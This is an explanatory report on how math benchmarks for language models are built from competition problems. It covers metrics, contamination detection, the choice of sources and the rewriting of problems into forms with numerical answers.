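# Building Math Benchmarks for Language Models from Competition Problems: Numerical Answers, Independent Solving and Verification

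## What a final-answer math benchmark is and how one is built

A math benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to language models to measure and compare their ability. In a final-answer benchmark, a program compares the model's answer, usually a number, with the answer on file and marks it right or wrong, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. A problem together with its listed answer is called an item, and the list of answers treated as correct is the answer key.

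Some builders of such benchmarks write their own problems, but far more take them from mathematics competitions for school and university students. These competitions come in three formats.

### Contest formats

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a short-answer contest. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of models, describes it as 15 problems to be solved in three hours without calculators, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. The organizers set two versions a year, so one year's AIME gives a benchmark 30 problems. The exam is hard. According to *AIME* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, only students in the top 5% of an earlier round may take it, and the median entrant has historically solved between four and six of the 15 problems. The AIME appeals to benchmark builders because grading an answer only requires checking whether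 two integers match.

Many answers in the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) are fractions or expressions with roots, so a program has to check whether two different-looking expressions are equal. A few problems call for a proof or a construction, which no answer key can cover. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) dropped those problems when they turned the February 2026 tournament into a test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and kept 33.

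Proof olympiads grade written proofs, not just final answers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and graders give each proof 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. A correct answer with a bad argument earns little. Grading takes expert labor. The instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) require a reference solution and a separate set of partial-credit rules for each problem, a check of every step, and special care with solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Benchmark builders who want olympiad difficulty without having to grade proofs therefore often rewrite proof problems to have numerical answers.

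### Why builders use contest problems

Contest problems are hard, and the builder knows in advance how hard from the scores of human entrants. They are also self-contained. A few AIME problems come with a diagram, but Vals AI could leave the diagrams out because the text contained everything a solver needed. Contest problems also come with answers, and usually full solutions, so the builder starts with a draft answer key.

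In *MathArena*, which introduced a platform for testing models on newly held contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) add that organizers check their problems for originality and supply new ones every year. Cost is another reason to use contest problems. Evaluating more than 50 models on 162 problems cost them about $2,000 in model calls, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

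Public problems can end up in a model's training data (contamination), and published answers can be wrong.

### Accuracy, repeated runs and saturation

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers in agreement with the key. Language models are random to a degree, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and evaluators therefore run each item several times. Suppose a benchmark has five items and a model answers each of them four times:

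| Item | Right answers in 4 runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no |

The average over k = 4 runs is 12 right answers out of 20, or 60%. Papers report this as avg@4 or "pass@1 averaged over 4 runs". A single run of the same model could have scored between 40% and 80%, depending on whether it got items 3 and 4 right.

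Pass@k measures something else: the share of items that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@4 in the example is four items out of five, 80%. For smaller k there is a formula. If a model gave c right answers in n runs of an item, a random choice of k of those runs contains at least one right answer with probability

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For item 4 and k = 2 this is 1 − 3/6, or one half; averaging over the five items gives a pass@2 of 70%.

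The two measures can differ widely on real tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 69% on the hardest class of short-answer problems the group examined, although it had solved every one of them at least once in four runs. Epoch AI interpreted the gap as a lack of reliability rather than of capability. By 2026 the best average on a whole AIME was 97%. Pass@k overstates how useful a model is, because a user without the answer key cannot tell which of the four answers to believe. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k more than they inflate the average.

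Scores on small tests are noisy even after averaging over repeated runs. Balunovic and colleagues treat each answer as independently correct with probability p, so the average score over N answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. GPT-5's 2025 score of 91%, from four runs on each of 130 problems across four contests, had a 95% interval of ±2.4 percentage points. For one AIME, with 120 answers, the same formula gives about ±5 points. These intervals are too narrow for predicting scores on new problems, because four attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of four problems.

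A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum can be below 100%. If the listed answer to item 5 in the example is wrong, a model that solves every item correctly scores 80%, so the test saturates at 80%.

### The steps of construction

Building a final-answer benchmark from contest problems takes six steps.

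1. Source. The builder chooses contests and collects the statements, the answers and the published solutions, meaning those that the contest itself, a book or a forum has printed.
2. Filter or rewrite. Numerical-answer filtering keeps only the problems whose answer is a number, or a similar object, that a program can check. The builder discards the others or rewrites them so that they end in such an answer.
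3. Solve. A person or a model works out each answer before seeing the published solution or anyone else's answer. This is independent solving.
4. Cross-check. The builder compares the new answer with the published one. Where they disagree, adjudication follows: the builder decides which is right or drops the problem.
5. Grade. The models under test answer the items, and a program, or a second language model acting as a judge model, decides whether each answer matches the key.
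6. Audit. After release, somebody searches the benchmark systematically for key errors: items whose listed answer is wrong or incomplete, or whose statement does not determine a single answer.

The work each step takes depends on the source. For HMMT, Dekoninck and colleagues ran the official PDFs through text-recognition software, then checked and corrected every problem by hand. Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, publishes no answers, so they submitted the models' answers to the site and built the answer key from the ones it accepted.

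### From word problems to olympiads

Later benchmarks followed the pattern of two datasets from 2021, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH contains competition-style problems, each with a worked solution and a standardized final answer. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described both as largely saturated.

AIME took their place, and scores were low at first. On the sixty AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, Vals AI measured 14% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 71%, and GPT-5 reached 93% in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 98%, when Vals AI last updated its results page in April 2026.

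Other builders turned to olympiads for harder problems, producing OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH in 2024 and OlymMATH in 2025. These collections draw on past contests that had been online for years. The MathArena group instead waited for new contests and tested models within days of each. In August 2025 it also looked for problems that the best models could not solve. It searched the year's competitions, converted proof problems to final-answer form where that did not make them much easier, and gave four leading models four attempts at each candidate problem. All sixteen attempts failed on twelve problems, which became a set named Apex. Another 48, which at least one model had solved at least once, became the Apex Shortlist. The best scores on the two sets have since risen to 80% and 94%.

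### Where things stand in late 2026

| Test | Best result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, that year's problems | 95% (GPT-5) | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| HMMT February, that year's problems | 92.5% (Grok 4) | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apex, 12 items | 0% for the four models used to select it | 80% |
| IMO, proofs | 35 of 42 points | 42 of 42 points |

The 2026 figures for AIME and HMMT are the MathArena group's newest, and stronger models have come out since. The group has retired both contests because of saturation, and Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models for the same reason. Short-answer contests are now used mainly to evaluate smaller models and new training methods. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from August, still reports results on AIME 2026, averaged over eight runs.

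The final-answer format is now also used for research mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues extract questions every month from newly posted papers, and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 90% of the questions in the October 2026 edition.

AI systems took a little longer to do well on proof contests. At IMO 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point below gold, but they needed two to three days of computation, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later Google DeepMind (2025) announced 35 points for a model that worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the IMO's graders confirmed the score. OpenAI reported the same score, but former medalists rather than the IMO graded its solutions (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Both companies used special systems. GPT-5, the best model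 the MathArena group could test on those problems in 2025, averaged 16 points, too few for a bronze medal.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO, a mark that seven of the 666 human contestants reached, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, had to submit within a time limit without human help, and sent their proofs to the organizers for grading. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and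 Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four.

Das's test was informal, but stricter tests gave similar results. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the marking. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems under that rule, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in the agent system the report introduces. GPT-5.6 Sol fell at least two points short in OpenAI's agent, so the choice of software around a model still matters. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an agent workflow built on GPT-5.6 that solved formal versions of all six problems.

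Nvidia's official entry did less well than some others, scoring 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that two separate panels of model graders had each given it about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each, and the team suspects that the model graders share a blind spot. Several models used to check an answer key may likewise agree because they share a blind spot.

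Errors in the answer key matter more at these scores. When models solved 12% of a test, one key error among thirty items lowered their score by an average of 0.4 points, too little to notice. For a model that solves 97%, the same error lowers the score by 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3 points it is short of a perfect score. The three points missing on AIME probably don't come from key errors, because so many people check that contest. Far fewer people check a set that a small team has assembled from forum posts and rewritten olympiad problems. One item in Vals AI's set of sixty AIME problems is worth 1.7 points, more than the 1.25 points that separate the second-placed model from the eleventh.

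A proof olympiad has some protection here, because its graders read the argument and can recognize a correct solution that nobody expected. A final-answer benchmark is graded by a program that only compares each answer with the key, so it cannot detect an error in the key. When a model that can write six complete IMO proofs gives a different answer from one copied from a forum, the copied answer may well be wrong.

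## Choosing contests and sources that models have not memorised

Even with a perfect answer key, scores can be wrong if the problems were in a model's training data, because the model may give the answers without solving the problems. Balunovic and colleagues point out that a developer can also contaminate a benchmark without training on it, by using its results to choose settings or to pick among candidate versions of a model. The released version is then one that happened to do well on those problems.

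The effect on a score depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model would solve a share p of the problems unaided and also recalls the answers to a share m of them, easy and hard alike. Its expected score is

m + (1 − m)p,

which is m(1 − p) too high. A model that can solve half the problems and recalls a fifth of them scores 60% instead of 50%. A model that can solve 95% gains one point from the same recall. Contamination therefore does most damage on hard tests and among weaker models, where it can reverse a ranking: a model that can solve half the problems but recalls 40% of them scores 70%, and overtakes a clean rival that solves 65%.

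### Detecting contamination

The most reliable test for memorisation is to compare a model's score on a contest held after its release, which cannot be in its training data, with its score on an older edition. The two editions may differ in difficulty, so Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to adjust for this. If the top 10% of students scored at least 60% on the older exam and at least 50% on the newer one, a model that scores 50% on the newer exam should score about 60% on the older one. A score well above 60% on the older exam suggests that the model has memorised some of its problems.

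In 2025 they made this comparison between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected from the human results. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. It solved a third of AIME 2025 (the best models now solve nearly all of a new AIME), so by the formula above it would have had to recall roughly three fifths of the 2024 answers to gain 40 points. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, probably because that contest is less famous and its problems appear less often in training data. This difference also weakens the objection that some problems are hard for people but easy for models, because that mismatch would have to be large on AIME and small on HMMT to explain the results. However, the comparison can miss contamination in a model released after both exams, because the model may have been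 trained on both and would then show no gap.

In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a forum where competition students post problems and solutions. All 17 models they listed did worse on questions posted in 2024 than on questions from 2023. This evidence is weaker because the drops, though 4% to 24% in relative terms, were only 1.2 to 3.9 points in absolute terms, and no human scores exist to show whether the 2024 questions were harder. Some questions posted in 2024 may also be older, since anyone can post an old problem.

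Overlap matching looks for any run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram, that a benchmark problem shares with a training set. Mahdavi and colleagues deleted training examples that shared a 10-gram with a common benchmark, and used a stricter limit of eight words for their own test questions. Both limits produce errors. "The number of ordered pairs of positive integers" is eight words long and occurs in many unrelated problems, while a reworded copy of an old problem may share no long run with the original. Outsiders also cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they can only compare a problem with public datasets.

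Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, checked for memorization by testing models instead of inspecting their training data. They chose five points in the text of each problem and answer in OlymMATH, their olympiad benchmark, and measured how well a model predicted the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) from each point. They then repeated the test on three versions reworded by another model, since a model that has memorized a text should continue the original better than a paraphrase. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the normalized difference between the original and reworded results was 39% on PolyMath, a collection taken largely from famous contests, and 18% on the English version of OlymMATH. For InternLM2-Math-7B, the figures were 35% and 1%.

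Sun and colleagues caution that such figures are useful only for comparing benchmarks, because they depend on the model that does the rewording. The 18% figure supports this caution, since OlymMATH's English text is a translation made after Qwen2.5 came out, and the model cannot have memorized it word for word. Some of the difference must have another cause, perhaps that the paraphrases are harder to predict.

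A third way to detect memory is to change the numbers in a problem and see whether the model still solves it. An, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AMO-Bench*, give a suitable example from their benchmark of fifty newly written problems. Positive numbers x₁, …, x₂₀₂₄ satisfy x_k + x_m ≥ km whenever k < m, and the solver must find the smallest possible sum. Pairing neighbors (x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, and so on) gives the lower bound

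1·2 + 3·4 + … + 2023·2024 = 1,382,935,444,

and the choice x_k = k²/2 − 1/4 attains it. With 10 in place of 2024, the answer is 1·2 + 3·4 + … + 9·10 = 190.

A model that has memorized only the long number will fail the changed version, but one that remembers the pairing will solve it immediately. Balunovic and colleagues object to changed-number benchmarks because the new problems still follow the same line of reasoning. The builder also has to solve each variant, since changing a number can leave a problem without an answer. With 3 in place of 2024, this problem has none, because the sum can get arbitrarily close to 6 but never reach it.

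### Newly held contests

None of these tests can prove that a problem is unknown to a model. The MathArena group tests models before they can have trained on the problems. After each contest, it extracts the problems from the original source, puts them in a standard template and checks each one by hand for typos and inconsistencies. It then runs the models within a few hours or, at most, a few days. It evaluates each model once per contest, with four answers to every question and the provider's recommended settings, so that nobody tunes a model to the problems. The leaderboard shows a warning beside models released after the contest. Training takes much longer than a few days, so a company is unlikely to train a model on the problems before the group tests it.

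The 2025 contests yielded 162 problems: 130 from four short-answer contests, 20 from Project Euler and 12 from two proof olympiads. The group asked the organizers for permission to publish the problems, and all agreed.

The main weakness of this source is that few contests are hard enough. The group tried the Kangaroo, a well-known school contest, but dropped it because models already solved it. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues warned that the harder short-answer contests might saturate as early as 2026, and they did. Even a new olympiad no longer distinguishes between the top agent systems. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Kimi K3, an open model, earned full marks on the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics using the paper's agent system.

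A new contest may also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They list eight of the thirty AIME problems and one of the thirty HMMT problems as having already appeared online in similar form. An outside researcher reported two of these. The first AIME problem, about number bases, resembles a question on Quora, and the HMMT problem resembles a puzzle about the longest path on a 3×3 grid.

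Eight out of thirty problems is a lot for an exam whose organizers check for originality. Balunovic and colleagues judge that the overlap did not affect the overall results, because most of these problems are easy. The exam order supports this, since each of the eight is among the first ten questions of its version of AIME, which An and colleagues consider too easy for testing strong models. The overlap could matter more for a weaker model, which earns most of its points on those questions.

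### Printed books and magazines

Sun and colleagues picked OlymMATH's problems by hand from specialized printed magazines and textbooks, deliberately leaving out online collections. They chose difficult problems on varied topics, with answers that were easy to check. They described any figures in words and dropped problems where that was impossible. A silver medalist of the China Mathematical Olympiad and two winners of provincial first prizes then checked and revised the problems and solutions. At least two of the three reviewed each problem.

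OlymMATH has 200 problems with numerical answers, half of them easy and half hard, and another 150 in the formal language Lean. The 200 numerical problems are more than new short-answer contests supply in a year, and a builder who uses printed sources does not have to wait for the next contest. But somebody has to find and copy every problem, and printed problems may still be in training data, because students post magazine problems on forums and the data may include scanned books. The continuation test suggests that models have memorised less of OlymMATH than of PolyMath, but it cannot show that a given problem was absent from their training data.

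The sources were in Chinese, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted an English translation, GPT-4o refined it, and two human experts checked the mathematics and the language. Translation changes the wording completely, so a translated copy of a well-known problem will pass any n-gram check, but the solution method stays the same, as it does when the numbers are changed.

Language also affects scores. In 2025 most models did better on OlymMATH in English than in Chinese. On the hard problems the difference was 8 points for Qwen3-235B and 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although o3-mini did slightly better in Chinese. Sun and colleagues analyzed the answers of 14 smaller models and found a significant gap in every subject and at both levels of difficulty. Part of the gap was unrelated to mathematics, because the grading program more often failed to extract a result from wrong answers in Chinese than from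 those in English.

The models' higher scores in English are mildly reassuring, because a model that had memorised the Chinese magazines ought to do better in Chinese. However, models are trained on far more English than Chinese, and that advantage could hide some memorisation.

### Little-circulated regional olympiads

Hundreds of national and regional olympiads offer a middle option between famous contests and printed sources, since few people outside their own country read them. The builder collects the problem sheets, translates them, searches the web for each problem and keeps those with a checkable answer. EEFSUVA, a benchmark built from East European contests, follows this approach. The best evidence for the approach is indirect. Models showed much less sign of having memorised HMMT than AIME, which is more prominent.

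The supply of problems is large, but many do not suit a final-answer benchmark. Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the questions on AoPS by type and found that 29% had a numerical answer and 32% required a proof. If regional olympiads have a similar mix, a builder who keeps only problems with numerical answers will discard more than two thirds of those collected. The share may be higher, since regional rounds often follow the proof format of the IMO.

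Even a problem from a small contest can end up in training data. AoPS users post at least 15,000 mathematical questions a year, and the problem may reach the forum soon after the contest. It may attract little discussion there. More than 60% of the questions that Mahdavi and colleagues extracted had only one answer. The training data may then include the problem with a solution that hardly anyone has checked. This is the worst case for a benchmark builder, because some models have seen the problem and the answer may be wrong.

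### Newly written problems

A benchmark builder who doesn't trust any existing source can commission new problems. An and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, built AMO-Bench this way in four stages.

1. Creation. Experts who have won olympiad awards or designed contest problems each write a problem, its answer and a step-by-step solution.
2. Quality review. At least three experts review each problem blind. They check that the statement is unambiguous, that the solution is correct, and that the problem needs no mathematics beyond the usual olympiad syllabus.
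3. Originality review. A program compares the problem with existing datasets, such as past AIME exams, by 10-gram matching. The team searches the web for similar material, and the expert reviewers report any close match they remember from past competitions.
4. Difficulty review. An expert confirms that the problem is at least as hard as an IMO problem, and the team keeps only problems that at least two advanced models fail to solve consistently.

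The yield is small, and each problem is expensive. In the published version of *AMO-Bench*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) report a fee of $150 to $200 for every problem that passed the final check, so fifty problems would cost $7,500 to $10,000.

When AMO-Bench came out in October 2025, GPT-5 had the best score, 52.4%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 63.1% in November. Qwen3-Max-Thinking set the latest record, 65.1%, in February 2026, according to the leaderboard in the project's repository, Meituan LongCat's *AMO-Bench* (2025). That record is older than the models that earned full marks at the 2026 IMO, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models would score today.

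The originality review missed overlaps with earlier work in three of the fifty problems. Users pointed out that Problem 26 is effectively the same as an existing contest problem, and Meituan LongCat also lists Problems 38 and 39 as similar to two research papers. Liu and colleagues still described all fifty as entirely original in July 2026. Such misses are to be expected, because a 10-gram check finds only copied wording, a web search depends on the right search terms, and three reviewers can remember only so many contests. An author may also reinvent a known problem without knowing it.

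The quality review also missed two errors in the statement of Problem 35, which involves five integers that add up to k. The statement required the integers to be positive when the author meant non-negative, and it lacked a condition on the number 1. A user noticed, and the team corrected the statement five days after release. The right answer under the original wording was 7656, so a model that solved the problem as written would have been marked wrong. Translators can easily introduce the first error, because *positif* includes zero in French mathematical usage and "positive" in English does not.

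### Secrecy and checking

Three experts had read Problem 35 before release, and the error lasted less than a week once the public could read it. Suppose each reader who works through a problem independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error. The chance that three readers all miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. With twenty readers, it is below 0.1%. Real readers are less independent, because people who look at the published answer first tend to accept the same mistakes, but the number of readers still makes a large difference.

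The sources that models are least likely to have seen are also the ones with the least reliable answers. Every contestant who loses a point on AIME has a reason to dispute the official answer. Two or three reviewers checked each OlymMATH problem, in addition to any checking by the magazine it came from, but they could already see the answer. A forum answer may have been checked only by the person who posted it. When graduate students checked a sample of the forum-based test by Mahdavi and colleagues, they marked 88% of the answers correct.

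New contests come closest to providing problems that are both unseen and well tested. On the day of the exam, the problems are new to the models, apart from near-duplicates, and the organizers have already tested them. Within days, thousands of contestants have tested them too. However, the benchmark builder must accept the difficulty the organizers choose, which is no longer high enough for the strongest models.

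Sun and colleagues concede that no fixed benchmark can avoid leaks permanently once it is public, and they propose periodically adding new problems from similar printed sources. Along with OlymMATH, they also released expert solutions and 582,400 model responses, which help people check the answer key but can also be used directly as training data.

Scores obtained after release are harder to interpret for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro was tested on AMO-Bench 24 days after the problems went online, too soon for it to have trained on them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking set its record more than three months after release and could have trained on the problems, so its two-point lead may reflect contamination rather than better mathematics.

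Some builders keep their problems private instead, including the makers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders then cannot verify the results, and that the owners may give only some companies access. An error like the one in Problem 35 could also stay in a private answer key for years, because the only people who could find it are those who missed it the first time.

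A builder who tests models before publishing the problems gets a clean first round of scores and still lets readers check the answers. If readers find an error, the builder can correct the key and regrade the stored responses, without rerunning the models on problems that may since have entered their training data.

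## Selecting and rewriting problems so that the answer is a checkable number

Most problems in a contest archive cannot go into a final-answer benchmark unchanged. A usable problem has a single, exact answer that follows from its text alone and that a program can compare with the key. Many excellent problems violate at least one of these requirements because organizers write for human graders, who can resolve most such issues while reading a solution.

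### The four tests

A problem that begins with "Prove that" has no final answer to store in the key. Problems that ask for an example are also unsuitable because they have too many correct answers. If thousands of sets of integers have the required property and the key lists only one, the grading program will reject all the others.

A problem's text does not determine the answer if it refers to a figure that the solver cannot see. In *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024), 57% of the 8,476 mathematics and physics problems come with images. An unstated convention also leaves the answer undetermined, but is harder to notice. For example, five people can sit at a round table in 120 ways if the chairs are different, in 24 ways if only the order around the table matters, and in 12 if mirror images also count as the same. A program accepts only the answer in the key, although a human grader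 would probably accept any of the three with a clear explanation.

A problem may also describe an object that doesn't exist. *OTIS Mock AIME 2026 Report*, by the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2026), describes a practice exam in which Problem 13 gave a quadrilateral a perimeter of 3000, which would have forced one of its lengths to be negative. Most contestants who found the intended method still arrived at the same number. The organizers changed the perimeter to 2048 and gave credit for the answer to either version. A final-answer benchmark with the original wording would have given no credit to a model that pointed out the contradiction.

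Requiring exact answers excludes estimation problems. Some team contests ask for a rough value of a quantity, such as the number of twelve-digit primes, and award points for closeness. To score these problems, a benchmark builder would have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, and the scores would depend on that decision.

An answer can pass all these tests and still be hard to compare. One olympiad problem asks for all integers m with a certain property, and the answer is "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". That answer is unique and exact, but a solver can phrase it in many ways.

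### Which answers the benchmarks admit

Benchmark builders differ on what counts as a checkable answer. The table below includes two sets not yet introduced in this report. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, IMO-AnswerBench, which Google DeepMind used while preparing for the 2025 IMO. The second comes from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a series of public competitions for models with hidden test problems.

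| Benchmark | Answers it admits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Numbers, expressions, equations, tuples, intervals | Proofs, which get no automatic score |
| OlymMATH | Real numbers and intervals | Sets, formulas with variables, complex numbers, words |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Any short answer, including functions and sets | Yes/no questions |
| FrontierMath | A Python object of a stated type, often an integer | Answers that code cannot produce within 30 seconds |
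| AIMO Prize | One integer | Everything else |

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. The prompt states which type of object the function must return, often an integer or an object from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A model can therefore submit a number too long to write out, or an exact expression with roots, without notation causing problems.

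The AIMO Prize has the narrowest rule for answers. They were whole numbers below 1,000 at first, and the third competition raised the limit to 100,000. A participant's notes on the first competition, *02 Data Understanding*, describe its problems as text only, with formulas in LaTeX. For the second competition, the organizers promised problems that needed reasoning rather than brute-force calculation or guesswork, according to a post in the Lean community's chat archive.

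A rule that allows more kinds of answers keeps more problems but makes the answers harder to compare. Luong and colleagues object that FrontierMath's rule narrows the range of problems and leaves the score exposed to small formatting errors, so they let a judge model compare the answers. Chen, Qin and Shu (2025), in *RIMO*, instead regard judge models as a source of noise. They rewrote 335 IMO problems so that each has a single integer answer, which a program can check by comparing two strings. Both objections are sound, but the integer rule moves the risk of error from grading to rewriting, where a mistake goes into the answer key and affects every model.

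### What the filter removes

Keeping only problems with numerical answers excludes whole kinds of mathematics. In OlympiadBench, 1,748 problems (21%) ask for a proof, and He and colleagues left them out of the automatic scoring because they knew of no accurate way to grade them. That share is low for an olympiad collection because two thirds of the problems are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam, where short answers are normal.

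Requiring a numerical answer limits the choice of geometry problems most. Luong and colleagues note that most olympiad geometry asks for proofs, and that their own geometry problems lean heavily toward computing angles and side lengths. They chose 100 problems from each of four subjects, but only 11 in geometry and 11 in algebra are at the level of the hardest IMO questions, compared with 46 in combinatorics and 47 in number theory. This is probably because hard combinatorics and number theory problems often have numerical answers, whereas hard geometry and inequality problems ask for proofs.

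This imbalance makes subject scores difficult to compare. In September 2025, Google's specialized system for the IMO scored 88% on the geometry problems and 69% on combinatorics. The selection of problems must explain part of that difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the same system scored 78% on number theory, which has just as many of the hardest problems as combinatorics.

The filter also removes problems that look easy to a person and that models handled badly. Luong and colleagues mention two, both below IMO level, that defeated every model they tested in 2025. In one, a + b + c = 1 for positive a, b and c, and the task is to prove that

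√a + √b + √c ≥ 3√3 (ab + bc + ca).

No model earned even partial credit. A builder could adapt the problem for a final-answer benchmark by asking for the largest constant that can replace 3√3. The solver would then only have to set a = b = c = 1/3, where both sides equal √3, and read off the constant. The other problem asks for a proof that no sequence of permitted repaintings turns one coloring of 101 stones into another. Its final-answer version would be a yes/no question. Some systems now write complete proofs for a whole IMO, so the strongest ones would have little difficulty with either problem, but a final-answer test could not have revealed the earlier weakness in writing proofs.

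### Rewriting the question

Builders rescue some of these problems by changing what the solver has to report. Every such change discards part of the original answer.

The simplest change is to fix a parameter. A problem from the 2005 selection test for the US team concerns 2n sets with m elements each. Any two sets share at most one element, each of the mn elements lies in exactly two sets, and the solver must find the largest m in terms of n. Each element belongs to a different pair of sets, and there are n(2n − 1) pairs, so mn ≤ n(2n − 1) and m is at most 2n − 1. Assigning one element to every pair attains the bound. IMO-AnswerBench sets n = 25, so the answer is 49. A grader can no longer tell from the answer whether the solver found sets that attain the bound, or even whether the solver knows the formula, since n + 24 also gives 49.

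If a problem has several solutions, the builder can ask for their sum. OlymMATH contains a good example, about a cube whose eight vertices lie at distances 0, 1, 2, …, 7 from a plane. The original asks for the possible edge length. Sun and colleagues ask instead for the sum of the squares of all possible edge lengths. To solve it, start from the vertex at one extreme in the direction perpendicular to the plane. The three edges that meet there advance by amounts a, b and c in that direction, and the square of the edge length is a² + b² + c². If the whole cube is on one side of the plane, then a, b and c must be 1, 2 and 4, which gives 21. The plane may also cut through the cube, however, and this allows three more cases:

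| a, b, c | Square of the edge length |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 21 |
| 1, 2, 7 | 54 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 66 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 69 |

The sum is 210. Here the rewritten question is stricter than the original, because a solver who overlooks the cutting plane will answer 21. But the program cannot measure how much a solver missed, so finding three of the four cases scores no more than finding none.

When a problem has infinitely many solutions, the builder can ask how many lie in a given range. The problem whose answer is all powers of 2 and all odd numbers becomes a question about how many such m there are from 2 to 2000. There are 999 odd numbers and ten powers of 2, so the answer is 1009. However, a solver can reach the right count from the wrong set of solutions. Someone who thought the solutions were the odd numbers and the multiples of 200 would also report 1009.

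Very large answers are best reported as remainders. AIMO problems often ask for the remainder on division by 100,000, and some stack several reductions. In one, 2²⁰ runners compete in a tournament, N is the number of possible final rankings, and the solver must find how many zeros N ends in and report the remainder of that count. Each extra step adds a calculation that the builder, or a solver who has understood the problem, can get wrong. The checking program also treats answers that differ by a multiple of the modulus as equal. With a modulus of 100,000, a random wrong answer has one chance in 100,000 of matching, but related answers can match more easily. With a modulus of 1,000, every factorial from 15! upward leaves the remainder 0, so a solver who gets 20! when the answer is 30! receives full credit.

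For an answer p/q in lowest terms, contests such as AIME ask for p + q. The inverted fraction then passes as well, since 3/7 and 7/3 both give 10, as does 1/9. On the other hand, a solver who leaves 3/7 as 6/14 reports 20 and gets nothing. The sum can also give away the method. An AIME problem from 2025 starts with x₁ = 25/11 and defines

x_{k+1} = (x_k + 1/x_k − 1)/3.

The solver writes x₂₀₂₅ as m/n in lowest terms and reports the remainder when m + n is divided by 1,000. For the first three terms, the sum of the numerator and denominator is 36, 432 and 62,208. Each sum after the first is the square of the previous one, divided by 3. Neither the numerator nor the denominator follows such a simple rule on its own, so asking for m + n gives the solver a hint to work with the sum.

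Yes/no questions need a larger change. IMO-AnswerBench took a problem that asks whether, for some positive integer n, infinitely many integer triples satisfy

((a + b)(b + c)(c + a) + a + b + c) / abc = n.

The rewritten version puts 4abc in the denominator, requires distinct positive integers, and asks for the smallest such n. The answer is 3. Luong and colleagues made the change to prevent guessing, but 3 is still the obvious first guess, because (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) is greater than 8abc when the integers are distinct, so the fraction always exceeds 2.

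A proof problem can be turned into a calculation in much the same way. In a geometry problem from the 2024 US selection test, the solver must prove that an angle is 45°. In the IMO-AnswerBench version, the solver must find a third of the angle, in degrees. A solver with a precise drawing can measure the angle and answer 15 without proving anything.

### IMO-AnswerBench's altered problems

Another reason to rewrite problems is to stop models from reciting memorized answers. Luong and colleagues picked 400 problems by hand from national, regional and international olympiads and changed every one, partly by hand and partly with language models. They reworded statements, renamed points, changed numbers and added irrelevant details. For example, the problem about 2n sets now also mentions a set of 50 random integers and the function x² + 2x + 1, neither of which affects the solution.

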